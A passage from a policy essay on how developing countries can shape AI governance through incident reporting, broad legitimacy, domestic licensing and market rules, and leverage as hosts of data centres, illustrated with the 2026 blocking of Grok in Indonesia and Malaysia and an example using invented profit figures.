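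Wider participation could add evidence that developers would otherwise miss. Suppose a chatbot gives the same dangerous medical advice in Swahili to a few people in each of several East African countries. Each country might consider its cases too minor to report, although together they would reveal a fault in the model. Schwab and colleagues found that the 20 jurisdictions in their survey, which include Kenya, had no mechanism for combining such related incidents and no duty to report near misses. Governments could fix both problems without a treaty or the agreement of either supplier.

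Annual reports may be too infrequent to guide thresholds, though. According to the panel's first report, the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months. At that rate, it would grow three- to eightfold between annual reports. The dangers the panel identified in one year's models might be an outdated guide to the next year's.

### Legitimacy

A limit that most of the world supports is harder to dismiss as a rich countries' project or a way to protect American companies. A government that breaks such a limit may also suffer politically, even if it never agreed to it.

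The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines had some influence of this sort. The United States never joined, but in 2014 it gave up producing the mines and said it would not use them outside the Korean peninsula. President Trump dropped this policy in 2020. Wide support for the treaty probably helped change American conduct, but it didn't make the change last. The United States also had other weapons that could serve many of the same purposes, whereas neither supplier regards its most capable AI models as easy to replace.

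Legitimacy influences a supplier only to the extent that the supplier wants it. China presents itself as a partner of developing countries and seeks their support at the UN, so open criticism from the Group of 77 would embarrass it. The Trump administration opposes the UN's role in AI governance and would probably think the same criticism confirmed that it was right. Broad support for a limit may therefore influence China more than the United States, even though the United States has more computing power to restrict.

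### Rules on use at home

A developing state can control how people use AI within its borders without other states' votes. It can require a licence, ban a product or refuse to buy it for government offices. Okolo and Raji report that a 2023 Kenyan bill would have required licences for AI and robotics, though critics said it was too narrow and lacked effective enforcement.

Researchers disagree about whether such rules change the model itself, and Schwab and colleagues describe two views of the EU's influence. Christoph argues that a company can sell the same model everywhere and change only the paperwork, so strict rules in one market need not affect any other. Iradukunda replies that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that making a different model for each market would cost too much. On this view, companies that sign the code end up following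 it worldwide.

The disagreement is partly about cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI company makes a profit of $4 million a year in one developing country. If a new law requires a safety report that costs $200,000, the company will write it. If the law requires a change to the model that costs $60 million, the company will leave. But if 16 similar countries pass the same law, the company would lose $64 million in yearly profit by leaving, so it would do better to change the model. It might then sell the safer version everywhere, because running two versions also costs money.

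This gives small states a reason to write common rules even if they can't win a vote at the UN. But their suppliers could still press individual governments to withdraw. If two countries in the example withdrew, the profit at stake would fall to $56 million, and the company would no longer make the change.

Rules on use also work better against some dangers than others. A Kenyan law can stop a Kenyan bank from using a biased model to refuse loans, but it can't protect Kenyans from a pandemic that someone abroad started with a model's help. The developer has to prevent that kind of danger by making the model safe before anyone can use it, or by not building it.

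### How much of this reaches developers?

A sceptic could accept that all of this has value but argue that it makes little difference to the companies that train the most capable models. Those companies answer to American and Chinese officials, their investors and their largest customers. When American companies agreed on a deadline for hiring safety auditors this December, they did so with American officials.

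The reply is too strong as a general claim. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, xAI's chatbot, because people were using it to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. xAI restricted the feature within days. British and Californian authorities were also investigating, so the restriction can't be credited to the two governments alone. But both governments buy American AI, and they still acted early and without a vote in any international body.

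The restriction on Grok cost little and addressed a harm that anyone could see. A capability threshold could delay or block a model that had cost billions of dollars, because of a harm that had not yet happened. A company would resist that much harder, and losing its sales in Indonesia would be a small loss by comparison. The lack of binding testing duties outside the EU suggests that few governments have tried to use their markets in this way. The sceptic is therefore mostly right for now about thresholds for the most dangerous capabilities.

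That could change if the United States and China agreed on a training limit and needed help to enforce it. A developer that reached the limit at home might move its next training run to a data centre in Malaysia or the Gulf, unless the host government had accepted the same limit. The host could ask for something in return for accepting it, such as a say in where the limit was set or how inspectors checked compliance.

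The United States could try to avoid that bargain by adding the limit to its chip licences, since most of those data centres run on American chips. It already monitors how Qatar uses the chips Qatar buys. But a licence gives Washington less leverage once the chips have arrived, and inspectors would still need the host's permission to enter the building. A state that hosts a large data centre may therefore have more influence over a future threshold than its single vote provides, even if all the centre's chips are American.
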